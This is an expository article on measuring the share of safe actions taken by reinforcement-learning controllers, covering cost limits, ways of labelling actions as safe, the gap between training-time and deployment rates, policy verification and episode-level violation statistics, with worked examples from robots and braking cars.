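# The share of safe actions as a measure of learned controllers, during and after training

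## What is being measured

The safe-action share of a controller is the number of its actions that satisfy a safety constraint, divided by the total number of actions counted. Researchers use it, or its complement, the rate of unsafe actions, mainly for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns through trial and error. Typical applications are data-centre cooling, robot arms and self-driving cars. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives a constraint for each: temperatures and pressures must stay below thresholds, the robot arm within limits on joint angles and torques, and the car a set distance from obstacles.

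The share of safe actions depends heavily on which actions go into the count. A controller usually behaves worse during training than afterwards, so the share over all its actions since its first attempt can differ a good deal from the share over its actions after training.

### Learning by trial and error

At each step, a controller of this kind receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. The action changes the situation, and the next step starts from there. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for robots in general, in which a robot's actions influence what it observes in the next cycle. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the controller observes to an action. After each step, the controller receives a reward, a number that is higher when the task is going well. An episode is one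 run from a starting state to an end and normally contains many steps.

*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) gives a small example with all of these parts. A simulated arm with two links, each 10 cm long, moves in a plane and has to bring its tip to a target without touching a round obstacle. The state includes the elbow angle, the joint velocities, and the positions of the target and the obstacle relative to the tip. An action is a small change in the two joint angles. A step lasts a hundredth of a second, and an episode ends after 200 steps or at the first collision. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the target, plus a bonus of 2 when the tip is within 3 cm of it, minus a penalty if the arm has hit something. The policy is a small neural network.

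At first, such a network produces more or less arbitrary movements. The training algorithm collects some episodes, compares the rewards that followed different actions, and adjusts the network to make the better actions more likely. It then repeats the process with the adjusted policy. Pham and colleagues ran this training for 15,000 episodes, or at most three million steps.

Nobody shows the controller the right move, so it can only learn that one action is better than another by trying both. Trying actions whose outcomes are still uncertain is called exploration, and some of those actions will cause collisions.

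A penalty for collisions doesn't solve this problem because it has an effect only after collisions have happened. Dalal and colleagues explain that a controller that begins with a random policy and no knowledge of its surroundings must violate the constraints often enough for the bad outcome to propagate back through its estimates. Suppose a car is learning to stop in front of a wall. It receives the penalty on impact, when it is too late to brake. The first crashes lower the estimated value of the last instant before the wall and perhaps little else. Further crashes lower the estimates for earlier instants, but the estimates favor braking only once the low values reach a point from which the car could still have stopped. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists such delayed consequences among the basic conditions that reinforcement learning must handle.

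*Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024) gives the same explanation for the repeated failures of two older methods in its tests. Both were model-free, meaning that they learned without a predictive model of the machine, and both could learn to avoid failures only after failing in the actual environment. Those algorithms are now dated, but the argument applies to any controller that starts with no knowledge. The solution is to supply knowledge in advance, for instance through a model of the machine or through a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes or replaces those it classifies as unsafe.

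### A separate cost, with a limit

The reward for the two-link arm combines collisions and progress towards the target in one number, so the designer has to decide how much to subtract for a collision. Pham and colleagues tried four penalties and averaged the results for each over three training runs with different random seeds. With a penalty of 20, the policy never learned to avoid the obstacle, because the best strategy was to rush to the target, collect the bonus, and possibly hit the obstacle, which just started a new episode. With a penalty of 1,000, there were fewer collisions, but the arm stayed near its starting pose and ignored the more distant targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 led to similar rewards, but there were half as many collisions with 200.

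This 2017 experiment used an algorithm from 2015, so the specific numbers matter little today. But it still matters that a designer could not have worked out the number of collisions from the size of the penalty without running the training. *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) makes this one of its two objections to including safety in the reward. The other is that a fixed penalty, even if it eventually produces a safe policy, does not address a requirement to stay safe throughout training.

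Their proposal was to standardise on an older formalism, the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the loop described above in mathematical form: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. ("Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action are all one needs for that probability.) The constrained version adds a cost, which is a second number at each step, for unsafe behaviour, and a cost limit, which is the largest average cost per episode that the designer will accept. For episodes of T steps, with reward r(t) and cost c(t) at step t and a cost limit d, the problem is:

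maximise E[r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)]

subject to E[c(1) + c(2) + … + c(T)] ≤ d

E is the expected value, meaning the average over a very large number of episodes with the same policy. The designer now sets d directly, in the units that matter, and leaves the trade-off between speed and safety to the algorithm. Ray and colleagues also argue for limiting the cost rather than minimising it, because safety requirements usually have a point at which they are satisfied, and lowering the cost further doesn't make the system usefully safer. That seems right for costs such as brief entry into a buffer zone, but less obviously so for injuries.

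*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still applies this sum-per-episode form to controllers that learn from a fixed set of recorded runs, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a finite-episode version to a controller for a machine whose response to actions is not known in advance.

The cost limit restricts the average cost over episodes. Suppose the limit is 25, and episodes with 0, 5 and 70 unsafe steps occur equally often. The average is 25, so the policy meets its limit, although a third of its episodes are far over it. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes this point with a process that must not exceed a maximum temperature. A step into the hot region incurs a high cost, but the constraint only keeps the expected total down and does not forbid any individual step of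 that kind. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) likewise warns that algorithms which constrain expected cost do not by themselves guarantee that each run stays within the safe region.

Many algorithms discount costs, multiplying the cost at each step by a factor that shrinks with time so that later costs weigh less. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) defines its cost constraint with discounting, but notes that many tasks state the limit as a plain, undiscounted sum over an episode, and that the limit and the sum must be on the same scale. If an episode of 1,000 steps has 25 unsafe steps and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, the discounted cost is about 22 when the unsafe steps come at the start and about 0.001 when they come at the very end. The plain sum is 25 in both cases and, unlike the discounted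 cost, can be converted into a share of safe actions.

### From costs to a share

Let I(t) be 1 if the action at step t is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. Over N steps,

safe-action share = [I(1) + I(2) + … + I(N)] / N

which is just the average of the indicator I. Now let the cost work the other way round, with 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one, so that c(t) = 1 − I(t). The cost rate is the sum of the costs divided by the number of steps:

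cost rate = [c(1) + c(2) + … + c(N)] / N = 1 − safe-action share

With 0/1 costs, the safe-action share is 1 minus the cost rate, so either can be calculated from the other. If a controller takes 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000 steps, the sum of costs is 25, the cost rate is 25/1,000 = 0.025, and the safe-action share is 97.5%.

The same arithmetic converts a cost limit into a minimum average share of safe actions, but the result depends on episode length. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 per episode requires an average share of at least 97.5%. With episodes of 200 steps, the same limit allows an average share as low as 87.5%.

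The identity fails when costs can take other values, as the general definition allows. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* both let the cost at a step be anything from zero up to some maximum. Suppose a robot gets a cost of 1 for each fragile object it touches, and in 10 of its 25 unsafe steps it touches two objects at once. The costs then sum to 35 and the cost rate is 3.5%, so one minus the cost rate is 96.5%. But there are still 25 unsafe steps, so the safe-action share is still 97.5%. To compute the share from a log of such costs, one first has to replace every non-zero cost with 1.

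### During learning and after it

People use this formula to estimate how much unsafe behaviour learning caused and how much the finished controller will cause. For the first, they compute the training-time share, which counts every step the controller took while its policy was still changing. For the second, they fix the policy, run it separately or observe it in use, and count only those steps to get the deployment share.

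The share of safe actions during training can easily differ from the share after it. A controller might act safely in 80% of its first 100,000 training steps and 99% of the next 900,000. Its training-time share is then 97.1% (80,000 + 891,000 safe actions out of a million). If the final policy keeps behaving as it did in those later steps, its deployment share is 99%. Using 97.1% to describe the finished controller would overstate its unsafe actions almost threefold (2.9% instead of 1%), and using 99% to describe the training run would leave out most of the unsafe actions that occurred in it.

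This way of scoring controllers grew out of simple counting. In 2017 and 2018, Pham and colleagues, Dalal and colleagues, and others counted how often a controller got into an unsafe state, such as a collision or a position out of bounds. In 2019, in the paper that introduced the Safety Gym benchmark, Ray and colleagues turned the count into a rate by dividing the sum of costs by the number of steps.

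Whether safety during training matters, or only safety after it, depends on where the controller learns. If it learns on a real machine, each unsafe step in training can cause damage that even a flawless final policy does not undo. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* therefore scores its methods by the number of failed episodes among the first 100 in the actual environment, when a new controller has had the least time to learn.

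When a controller learns in simulation, collisions during training harm nobody and just use computing time, so only the finished policy's behaviour matters. Pham and colleagues trained a six-jointed industrial arm in simulation for 7,000 episodes, including one variant without a safety filter. That variant learned to reach the target but not to avoid obstacles. When they ran its policy on the real arm with a balloon as the obstacle, the arm reached the target behind the balloon but knocked the balloon over on the way.

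Many projects fall in between, with a policy that learns first in simulation and then on the machine. If the aim is to count actual harm, only the steps on the machine belong in the training-time count, since simulated steps would dilute or inflate it. It can also make sense to report safety both during and after training. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) lists the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour separately from the safe rate of the best controller that training produced. On its self-driving-car task, for example, an ordinary learner had an average of about 6,400 such episodes over 30 trials, which could not be worked out from the controller's safe rate.

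The start of learning is not always clear, either. Dalal and colleagues reported zero violations for their safety filter, counted over evaluation episodes that they ran between the training episodes. But they had first fitted the filter to data from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each of which ended either at a time limit or when the controller violated a constraint. They reasoned that operators of real plants often have logged data already and would not need to generate it. Where such logs exist, it is fair to leave the preliminary episodes out of the count. On a new machine with no logs, someone would have to collect that data, and any violations along the way would belong in the count.

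## What counts as a safe action

The safe-action share is the fraction of a controller's actions that are labelled safe. Researchers decide which actions count as safe in several ways, which require different kinds of knowledge and can give very different scores. For example, a car that drives into a wall in six actions can score 0%, 83% or 100%, depending on the definition.

### Labels as functions of state and action

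A label is a function I(s, a) that returns 1 if action a is safe in state s and 0 if it isn't. The simplest version depends only on where the action leads:

I(s, a) = 1 if the next state s′ breaks no rule, and 0 otherwise.

Applying this label after the action requires only a list of forbidden states and a record of what happened, as in the collision counts of Pham and colleagues. Applying it before the action is harder because it requires predicting s′.

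When outcomes depend on chance, one must also choose whether to judge an action by what happened or by what could have happened. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, label an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step. Suppose a step next to a hole in the ice ends in the hole one time in ten. Their label counts every such step as unsafe, whereas a label based on what happened counts about a tenth of them as unsafe. They argue that engineers can often specify the forbidden pairs of state and action without a full model of the environment, for example with a rule against moving towards an adjacent hole.

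A label can also ignore the outcome and apply to the command itself:

I(s, a) = 1 if a is among the actions allowed in s, and 0 otherwise.

The set of allowed actions may be fixed, for example by a maximum torque, or it may change with the state. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) required that a robot arm should not rotate a joint any further when that joint is at the end of its range. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a wheeled robot that must never choose "forward" when its distance sensor shows an obstacle directly ahead.

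This rule-based label needs no model of the environment, so an engineer can test a policy against it before the machine moves. But the rules cover only the dangers their writer thought of. The survey also points out that checks of single decisions miss what happens later. A policy can pass at every step and still end in a violation because small errors add up.

The third label is about what remains possible after the action. A recoverable state is one from which some sequence of actions still avoids every violation. If R is the set of all such states, then

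I(s, a) = 1 if s′ is in R, and 0 otherwise.

Determining R requires knowing how the machine moves, how strong its brakes or motors are, and where the hazards are. This is much more than the other labels require, and in practice people approximate R.

One approximation uses reachable sets. A program takes a set of starting states and a controller, computes every state the system could reach over the coming steps, and checks whether any of them is forbidden. Exact computation is rarely feasible when the system includes a neural network, so the program computes a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. Marzari and colleagues note that the overestimate grows with the number of steps. Some actions therefore count as unsafe only because the computed set is too big.

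*RECREG* (2026) allows an action only if a backup policy could take over afterwards and keep the probability of a violation low enough. It estimates that probability with a model of the environment learned from data, either by calculating it exactly from the model or by sampling future paths. The sampling version needs at least (2/ε²) log(2/δ) paths for an error of at most ε/2 with confidence 1 − δ. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, that is 738 paths. Because the test uses one particular backup policy, it can reject an action from which a better policy would have recovered.

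Control engineers often use a barrier function instead. This is a function h(s) that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, use the condition

h(s′) ≥ (1 − η) h(s), with η between 0 and 1.

If the controller meets this condition at every step, the system never leaves the safe set. With η = 1, the next state only has to be inside the set, and with η = 0, h must not decrease. Values in between let the system approach the boundary only gradually. The condition is still current, although the learning algorithms in that paper are now old.

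Cheng and colleagues started from a rough model and used measurements to learn a correction to it, along with an error band that contains the true correction with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The safety label is then correct with the same probability.

### A car that brakes too late

A car is travelling at 20 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second, so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. A wall is 42 m ahead. The controller, which acts every half second, holds the car's speed for one step and then brakes as hard as it can.

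| Step | Action | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hold speed | 20 m/s | 32.0 m | 40.0 m |
| 2 | brake | 17.5 m/s | 22.6 m | 30.6 m |
| 3 | brake | 15 m/s | 14.5 m | 22.5 m |
| 4 | brake | 12.5 m/s | 7.6 m | 15.6 m |
| 5 | brake | 10 m/s | 2.0 m | 10.0 m |
| 6 | brake | hits the wall | – | – |

The car hits the wall during the fifth braking step, at about 9 m/s. If only a collision makes an action unsafe, only the last of the six actions is unsafe and the share is 83%. If an action is unsafe whenever it leaves the car in an unrecoverable state, all six are unsafe and the share is 0%, because from the end of step 1 the car is always 8 m short of the distance it needs to stop. If an action is safe whenever the command is within the pedals' limits, all six are safe and the share is 100%.

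One can also mark only the action that took the car out of the recoverable set:

I(s, a) = 0 if s is in R and s′ is not, and 1 otherwise.

This label also marks one action in six as unsafe, but it marks the first action instead of the last, which the collision label marked. The share of safe actions is 83% under both labels. The first action is clearly the one to look at when correcting the controller, because the last was full braking at 10 m/s, 2 m from the wall, and nothing better was available.

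Counting all six as unsafe is valid, but it instead measures how long the car was beyond rescue. It also turns a single error into a long run of unsafe steps. Anisimov and colleagues avoid this situation by assuming that every state with an unsafe action also has at least one safe action. The assumption is reasonable on their grid of ice and holes, where nothing has momentum, but it fails for this car from step 6 at the latest.

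The share of safe actions also depends on the length of a step. Suppose the controller drives in the same way but acts every tenth of a second. It now takes 28 actions before the impact. Under the collision label, one of them is unsafe, so the share is 96%. Under the recoverability label, 27 are unsafe, so the share is 4%. The first action is still safe because it leaves the car exactly the 40 m it needs.

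The barrier condition can be applied to the same example, with h equal to the distance left minus the distance needed. At the start h is 2, and holding speed lowers it to −8, which violates the condition for every η. If the wall is instead 52 m away, h starts at 12 and holding speed lowers it to 2. The car can still stop, so the action is safe with η = 1. With η = 0.5, h would have to stay at 6 or more, so the same action is unsafe. A barrier label can therefore be stricter than recoverability, and a reported share of safe actions is hard to interpret without the value of η.

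### Severity

Under all of these labels, a scratch counts the same as a wreck. A second car in the same position that never brakes hits the wall in its fifth step at 20 m/s. Under the collision label, its share of safe actions is 80%, against 83% for the car that braked late. But its impact carries five times the energy, because energy grows with the square of the speed, which is 400 for this car and 80 for the other.

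A graded cost instead measures the size of the violation, such as the impact speed, the depth by which a robot enters a forbidden zone, or the number of degrees above a temperature limit. The barrier condition also has a graded cost. Cheng and colleagues allow the condition to fail by an amount ε when the motors or brakes are too weak to meet it, and they attach a very large penalty to ε so that their filter keeps it as small as possible. In the example with the wall at 42 m and η = 1, holding speed misses the condition by 8 m.

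*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) objects to 0/1 costs for a different reason, which is that they carry too little information for learning. It replaces them with a local estimate. When the robot is in a risky state, the program samples nearby states, computes the action the policy network would choose in each, and uses the fraction of unsafe actions as the cost. If 30 of 100 nearby states would have led to a forbidden action, the cost is 0.3, even if the robot's actual action was safe. This warns the learner before anything goes wrong. The cost also depends on the policy as well as the action, so two policies that take the same action in the same state can receive different costs.

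A drawback of graded costs is that adding them up requires deciding how many small violations equal a large one. Summing penetration depths, for example, implicitly treats ten 1 mm scratches as equal to one 1 cm dent. It seems best to record the graded values and derive the 0/1 label from them with a stated threshold, because the graded values cannot be recovered from the label.

### Commands that the simulator corrects

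Labels based on the resulting state have another weakness in simulation. Many simulators don't let objects pass through each other. If a controller commands a robot to drive diagonally into a wall, the simulator removes the part of the movement that points into the wall and keeps the part that runs along it. The robot slides along the wall, and its recorded position is never inside it. The action is then labeled safe based on the recorded positions, even though the same command might cause a collision on a real robot.

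Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Triggered Search*, therefore audit the path that the controller commanded as well as the state that resulted. In their TwoRoom task, a disk has to reach a goal by way of a door. For each step the audit traces the disk along the straight line of the raw command, before the simulator's correction, and measures how deep it would have gone into an obstacle. It then subtracts any overlap that the disk already had at the start of the step. As a function of state and action, the single-step part of the audit is roughly

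I(s, a) = 1 if neither the commanded path nor the resulting state enters an obstacle by more than 0.5 pixels, and 0 otherwise.

This label needs the exact geometry of the obstacles and the original command. A log that contains only positions, or only the corrected movement, is not enough. (A safety filter that replaces unsafe actions creates a similar gap between the command and the movement, but there at least the designer put it in on purpose.)

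A whole run also fails if its added depths sum to more than about 1 pixel, or if the disk penetrates an obstacle for three steps in a row. For example, three penetrations of 0.4 pixels would each pass the single-step test, but their sum would fail the run. These thresholds are one way to turn graded measurements into a pass or fail without ignoring small violations that accumulate.

A controller that planned directly from camera images reached the goal in 203 runs (67.7%), but its commands broke the audit's rules in 89 of those, so it arrived safely in only 38.0% of all runs. Much of its success had come from sliding along walls. When Deng and colleagues changed the simulator so that the disk lost the rest of its movement on first contact, the same controller reached the goal in 39.0% of runs.

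The paper's own method predicts the risk of a plan and searches for a different one when the risk is too high. It arrived without collisions in 54.0% of runs, both with and without sliding. It would have ranked below the controller that drove into walls if the ranking had counted only arrivals under the default simulator.

How much this matters outside such tasks depends on the hardware. A slow robot with a rubber bumper may be able to slide along a wall without harm, in which case the audit is too strict. But a simulator's default collision handling is not evidence that the real robot can do this.

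### Visited states and possible inputs

So far the labels have applied to actions that a controller took. One can also ask what it would do in states that it has not met. Both cases fit the same formula. If π(s) is the action that the policy chooses in state s, then

share = the sum over all states of w(s) × I(s, π(s)),

where the weights w(s) add up to 1. If w(s) is the fraction of steps that the controller spends in s, the result is the ordinary safe-action share. If w(s) is the same for every state in some region, the result is the fraction of that region in which the policy would act safely.

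Corsi and colleagues introduced the second version in 2020 as the safe rate, with the violation rate as its complement. They began with rules for particular regions of input. For example, a small wheeled robot should turn right if one obstacle is too close on its left and another is in front, wherever the target is. The region for this rule consists of all sensor readings that meet those conditions. A program splits the region into smaller boxes until the network either follows or breaks the rule throughout each box, then adds up the sizes of the boxes where the network follows it. With several rules, the safe rate is the average over the rules.

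Corsi and colleagues called the method semi-formal because it estimates the range of the network's outputs over a box by running the network on a few sampled points and taking the smallest and largest outputs. A formal verifier computes bounds that are certain to contain every possible output, but these can be extremely loose. In one test, the true range of an output was 0.0091 wide. A leading verifier's bound for the whole input region was 11 wide, and the sampled estimate was 0.0063 wide. Because the estimate can be narrower than the true range, as it was here, the method can miss violations. On a standard set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, its safe rate was within 1 percentage point of the verifier's, and it was about five times as fast.

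They then followed the safe rate through training, with five random seeds per task. It was high at the start, which they attribute to robots staying at or near their initial position. After that it rose and fell roughly with success at the task. But around epoch 25,000 of the navigation task, the safe rate dropped while the robot kept reaching its targets as reliably as before. According to the authors, the network had begun to learn shorter routes that passed closer to obstacles. A robot arm showed a similar pattern. On the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, the safe rate and task success did not diverge in this way.

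The training algorithm dated from the 2010s, and the study doesn't show how often this drop occurs with newer algorithms. It does show that task success can't substitute for the safe rate. *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation* (2021), from the following year, supports this. It compared finished policies with similar returns and found that those from one seed violated a rule in about 9.3% of the input region, while those from another seed violated it nowhere in that region.

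Corsi and colleagues warned against reading a violation rate of 9.3% as a 9.3% chance of an unsafe action, because the states in a region are not equally likely to occur. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021), on a surgical robot, calls the violation rate an upper bound on the probability of a violation. That holds only if the robot enters the unsafe part of the region no more often than random sampling would, which nothing guarantees. The study rightly checked which states its robot met by running 1,000 episodes.

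Anisimov and colleagues show that the two measures can disagree in either direction. They trained a policy on one grid task, retrained it on another without any protection, and then tested it on the first task again. One measure was the fraction of safety-critical states (those with at least one unsafe action) in which the policy chose a safe action. The other was the fraction of episodes without any unsafe action.

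| Task | Safety-critical states with a safe choice | Episodes without an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 88% | 10% |
| Poisoned Apple | 93% | 100% |

On the frozen lake the policy was wrong in only 12% of the critical states, but it ran into them in nine episodes out of ten. In the other task the errors were in places where it never went. (The second column counts whole episodes, so it is harsher than a share of steps would be. The paper's formula for it actually averages over visited states, but the description and the results refer to episodes.)

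The violation rate over a region can be used to bound the violation rate over a controller's visits to it. If the controller visits no part of the region more than K times as often as uniform sampling would, the rate over visits is at most K times the rate over the region. For example, if the rate over the region is 2% and K = 10, at most 20% of the controller's actions there are unsafe. For robots with a safety filter, *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) proves bounds that link how often the filter has to act to the volume of input that a verifier could not certify as safe. Shrinking that volume in training therefore also reduces how often the filter has to act.

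Most later work has tried to compute the region's share more reliably. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces this research from ProVe, an early tool that overestimated the unsafe region, to a formal counting problem. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) defined that problem in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* as counting the inputs in a region for which the network breaks the rule, and dividing by the number of inputs in the region. In their small worked example, 8,951 of 10,201 inputs break the rule, a violation rate of 87.7%.

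Counting a network's unsafe inputs exactly is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest counting problems, so an efficient exact method is very unlikely. For an aircraft-collision network with only five inputs, an exact counter had no answer after 24 hours. An approximate method took four hours and put the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22%, with at least 99% confidence. An ordinary verifier would have returned a single counterexample, which doesn't show whether the network fails at one point or almost everywhere.

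Newer tools are much faster. In the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs of one aircraft collision-avoidance network, while a sampling-based method found 90.5% of them in 0.3 seconds. On a simulated lunar lander, the fast methods found only about three quarters of the unsafe inputs, so a violation rate computed from such a map would be about a quarter too low.

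These tools still evaluate one decision at a time. *VESPA* (2026) instead divides the possible starting states into regions and counts a region as safe only if the policy provably stays safe from there until the end of the episode. Starting states are still weighted uniformly, but the policy's own actions determine which later states matter. The proof overestimates the set of states the policy can reach, so it can reject regions that are safe. To check how often this happened on one of its tasks, *VESPA* simulated 1,024 episodes from each of 1,024 regions for six policies. At most 18 regions per policy could have been wrongly rejected, or 1.8 percentage points of the safe share.

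## From single steps to whole episodes

The safe-action share describes single steps, but a machine's operator often wants to know how likely a whole run is to finish without a violation. That likelihood depends on the length of the run and on whether the unsafe steps are scattered or clustered.

Let p be the chance that a step is unsafe and T the number of steps in an episode. If the steps were independent of each other, then

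chance of an episode without a violation = (1 − p)^T

If an episode has T = 1,000 steps and each step independently has probability p = 0.001 of a violation, the safe-action share is 99.9%, but only 37% of episodes are free of violations. With p = 0.0001, the figure rises to 90%. For 99% of episodes to be free of violations, the share would have to be about 99.999%. At a share of 97.5%, about one episode in 100 billion would have no violations.

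Real steps are not independent, but a simple count still links the two rates. The average number of unsafe steps per episode is pT. It is also v × m, where v is the episode violation rate (the fraction of episodes with at least one unsafe step) and m is the average number of unsafe steps in those episodes. So

v = pT / m

An episode of T steps that contains a violation has between 1 and T unsafe steps, so the share of such episodes, v, lies between the share of unsafe steps, p, and pT (or 1, if pT is larger than 1). For p = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, between 0.01% and 10% of episodes contain a violation. If unsafe steps occur independently, the share is 9.5%, close to the upper bound.

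At a share of 97.5% the range is much wider. All of these patterns have an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000:

| Where the unsafe steps fall | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|
| 25 in every episode | 0% |
| 100 in one episode out of 4 | 75% |
| 500 in one episode out of 20 | 95% |
| all 1,000 in one episode out of 40 | 97.5% |

All four also meet a cost limit of 25, which is why *SteinGate* (2026) considers limits on expected cost insufficient for many safety-critical uses.

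*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy its algorithm selects during learning keeps its expected cost within the limit. With δ = 0.025, that probability is at least 95%, but it refers to the randomness of the learning process and does not mean that 95% of episodes stay within the limit.

### Why unsafe steps cluster

One reason is that the state carries over from step to step. The car that braked too late could not return to safety for the rest of its run, and a robot that strays into a forbidden zone usually needs several steps to get out. Starting conditions matter too, because an obstacle on the shortest route makes the whole episode harder. And a policy that mishandles a situation will probably mishandle it again when it recurs.

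*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often robots break the same rule within an episode. It monitored seven robot policies on simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks, with 50 episodes per task. After each violation, the program resumes monitoring once the robot has recovered, so it can count several violations of the same rule in one episode. In the kitchen simulator, episodes with at least one violation of the collision rule had 3.1 to 4.5 of them on average. For cross-contamination, such as touching a clean bowl after raw food, the average was 2.6 to 3.2, and for most other rules it was exactly 1. How much clustering distorts a conversion from steps to episodes therefore depends on the kind of violation.

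The episode violation rate in the kitchen rose from 12% on the shortest tasks to 60% on the longest. The formula predicts part of this rise, since longer tasks have a larger T. But Huang and colleagues also divided violations by opportunities, the moments when a rule begins to apply, such as the start of a grasp. That rate rose too, from about 0.03 to 0.075, so the length of the tasks doesn't explain the whole increase.

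Opportunities for a violation are a useful third denominator, alongside steps and episodes. A robot with an empty gripper can't drop anything, so its steps raise the safe-action share without testing its grip. A robot that stalls early looks safe whether we count steps or episodes. Violations per opportunity isn't a probability, because a single lapse can lead to several violations. Contamination, for example, produced 1.15 to 1.96 violations per opportunity. In this study, the policies ranked in the same order by violating episodes and by violations per opportunity.

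Clustering also means that a thousand steps carry less information than a thousand independent trials, which widens the uncertainty of any measured share.

### Scoring episodes and their tails

Several papers from 2026 score whole episodes. In *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count an episode as violating if any step incurs a safety penalty, and report the fraction of violating episodes among 100 evaluation episodes. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, reports a separate fraction for each constraint. These fractions can't simply be added to get the fraction of episodes that break at least one constraint, because one episode can break several. If 10% of episodes break one constraint and 12.5% break another, the fraction that break at least one of the two is between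 12.5% and 22.5%.

Unlike a step rate, an episode rate does not distinguish a single brief lapse from sustained or repeated violation, as Huang and colleagues note. *SafeManip* therefore also reports the fraction of time steps that a robot spends in violation.

A variant gives each episode a cost budget and counts the episodes that exceed it. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for two methods on the Ant task. A-Lag exceeded its budget in 18.4% of episodes and Safe AD in 35.6%, but the average excess cost was about 2.2 for both. This average is the violation rate times the average overshoot in violating episodes, so the overshoot was about 12 for A-Lag and 6 for Safe AD. A-Lag is therefore safer only if overshooting by 12 is less than about twice as bad as overshooting by 6.

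One can also use the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α, which is the mean cost of the worst α share of episodes. For example, 40 episodes of 1,000 steps might have an average cost of 25. If each episode has 25 unsafe steps, the worst tenth also averages 25. If one episode is entirely unsafe and the others have no unsafe steps, the worst tenth is four episodes with an average cost of 250.

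Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, show how much a mean can hide. Their controllers play Craftax, a survival game, and a violation is an act such as killing a harmless animal for food. The study compared four ways of training, with three seeds each. On a plot of mean reward against mean violation rate, the four were indistinguishable. The authors then matched controllers by mean reward and looked at the worst tenth of episodes, where the intended budget was one violation per episode:

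| Training method | Violations per episode, worst tenth |
|---|---|
| Reward counts only while the episode is within its budget | 1.04 ± 0.07 |
| Limit on the expected cost | 1.14 ± 0.03 |
| Fixed weights for reward and violations | 2.20 ± 0.20 |

The gap between the first two methods is small given only three seeds, but fixed weights clearly did worse. The first method also received its running totals of reward and violations as input. To check whether these totals explained its result, Singh and colleagues gave them to a learner with fixed weights as well, and concluded that the training objective made the difference.

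Their explanation for the identical means also applies to the safe-action share. A mean over steps depends only on how often each combination of state and action occurs. Regrouping the same steps into different episodes would change neither the mean nor the share. More data would not fix this, because the share contains no information about how the steps were grouped.

Comparing a tail average with the mean recovers part of the grouping. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, ran five algorithms that are now history and reported both the mean cost of the finished policies and the mean over the worst half of episodes. On PointGoal, a navigation task, an algorithm called CPO had a mean cost of 42.6 and a worst-half average of 85.2. The second number is twice the first, so the better half of the episodes must have cost nothing. On a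 hopping robot with a speed limit, an algorithm called TRPO-Lag had 15.1 and 15.2, so the episodes within each training run cost almost the same. The hopper met the cost limit of 25. The navigator did not, although half of its episodes were clean. (With only ten evaluation episodes per run, these are rough figures.)

### Control frequency

As with the braking car, the share can change when the controller acts more often. Suppose a robot touches an obstacle for an instant once in 100 seconds. At 10 Hz, meaning ten actions per second, one step in 1,000 is unsafe and the share is 99.9%. At 100 Hz, one step in 10,000 is unsafe and the share rises to 99.99%, although the robot is no safer.

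By contrast, the share doesn't depend on the control frequency when a violation lasts a fixed time. If the robot spends 2 of the 100 seconds in a forbidden zone, that is 20 steps in 1,000 or 200 in 10,000, and the share is 98% at both frequencies. Most logs contain both kinds of violation, so converting a share from one frequency to another requires knowing how long the violations lasted.

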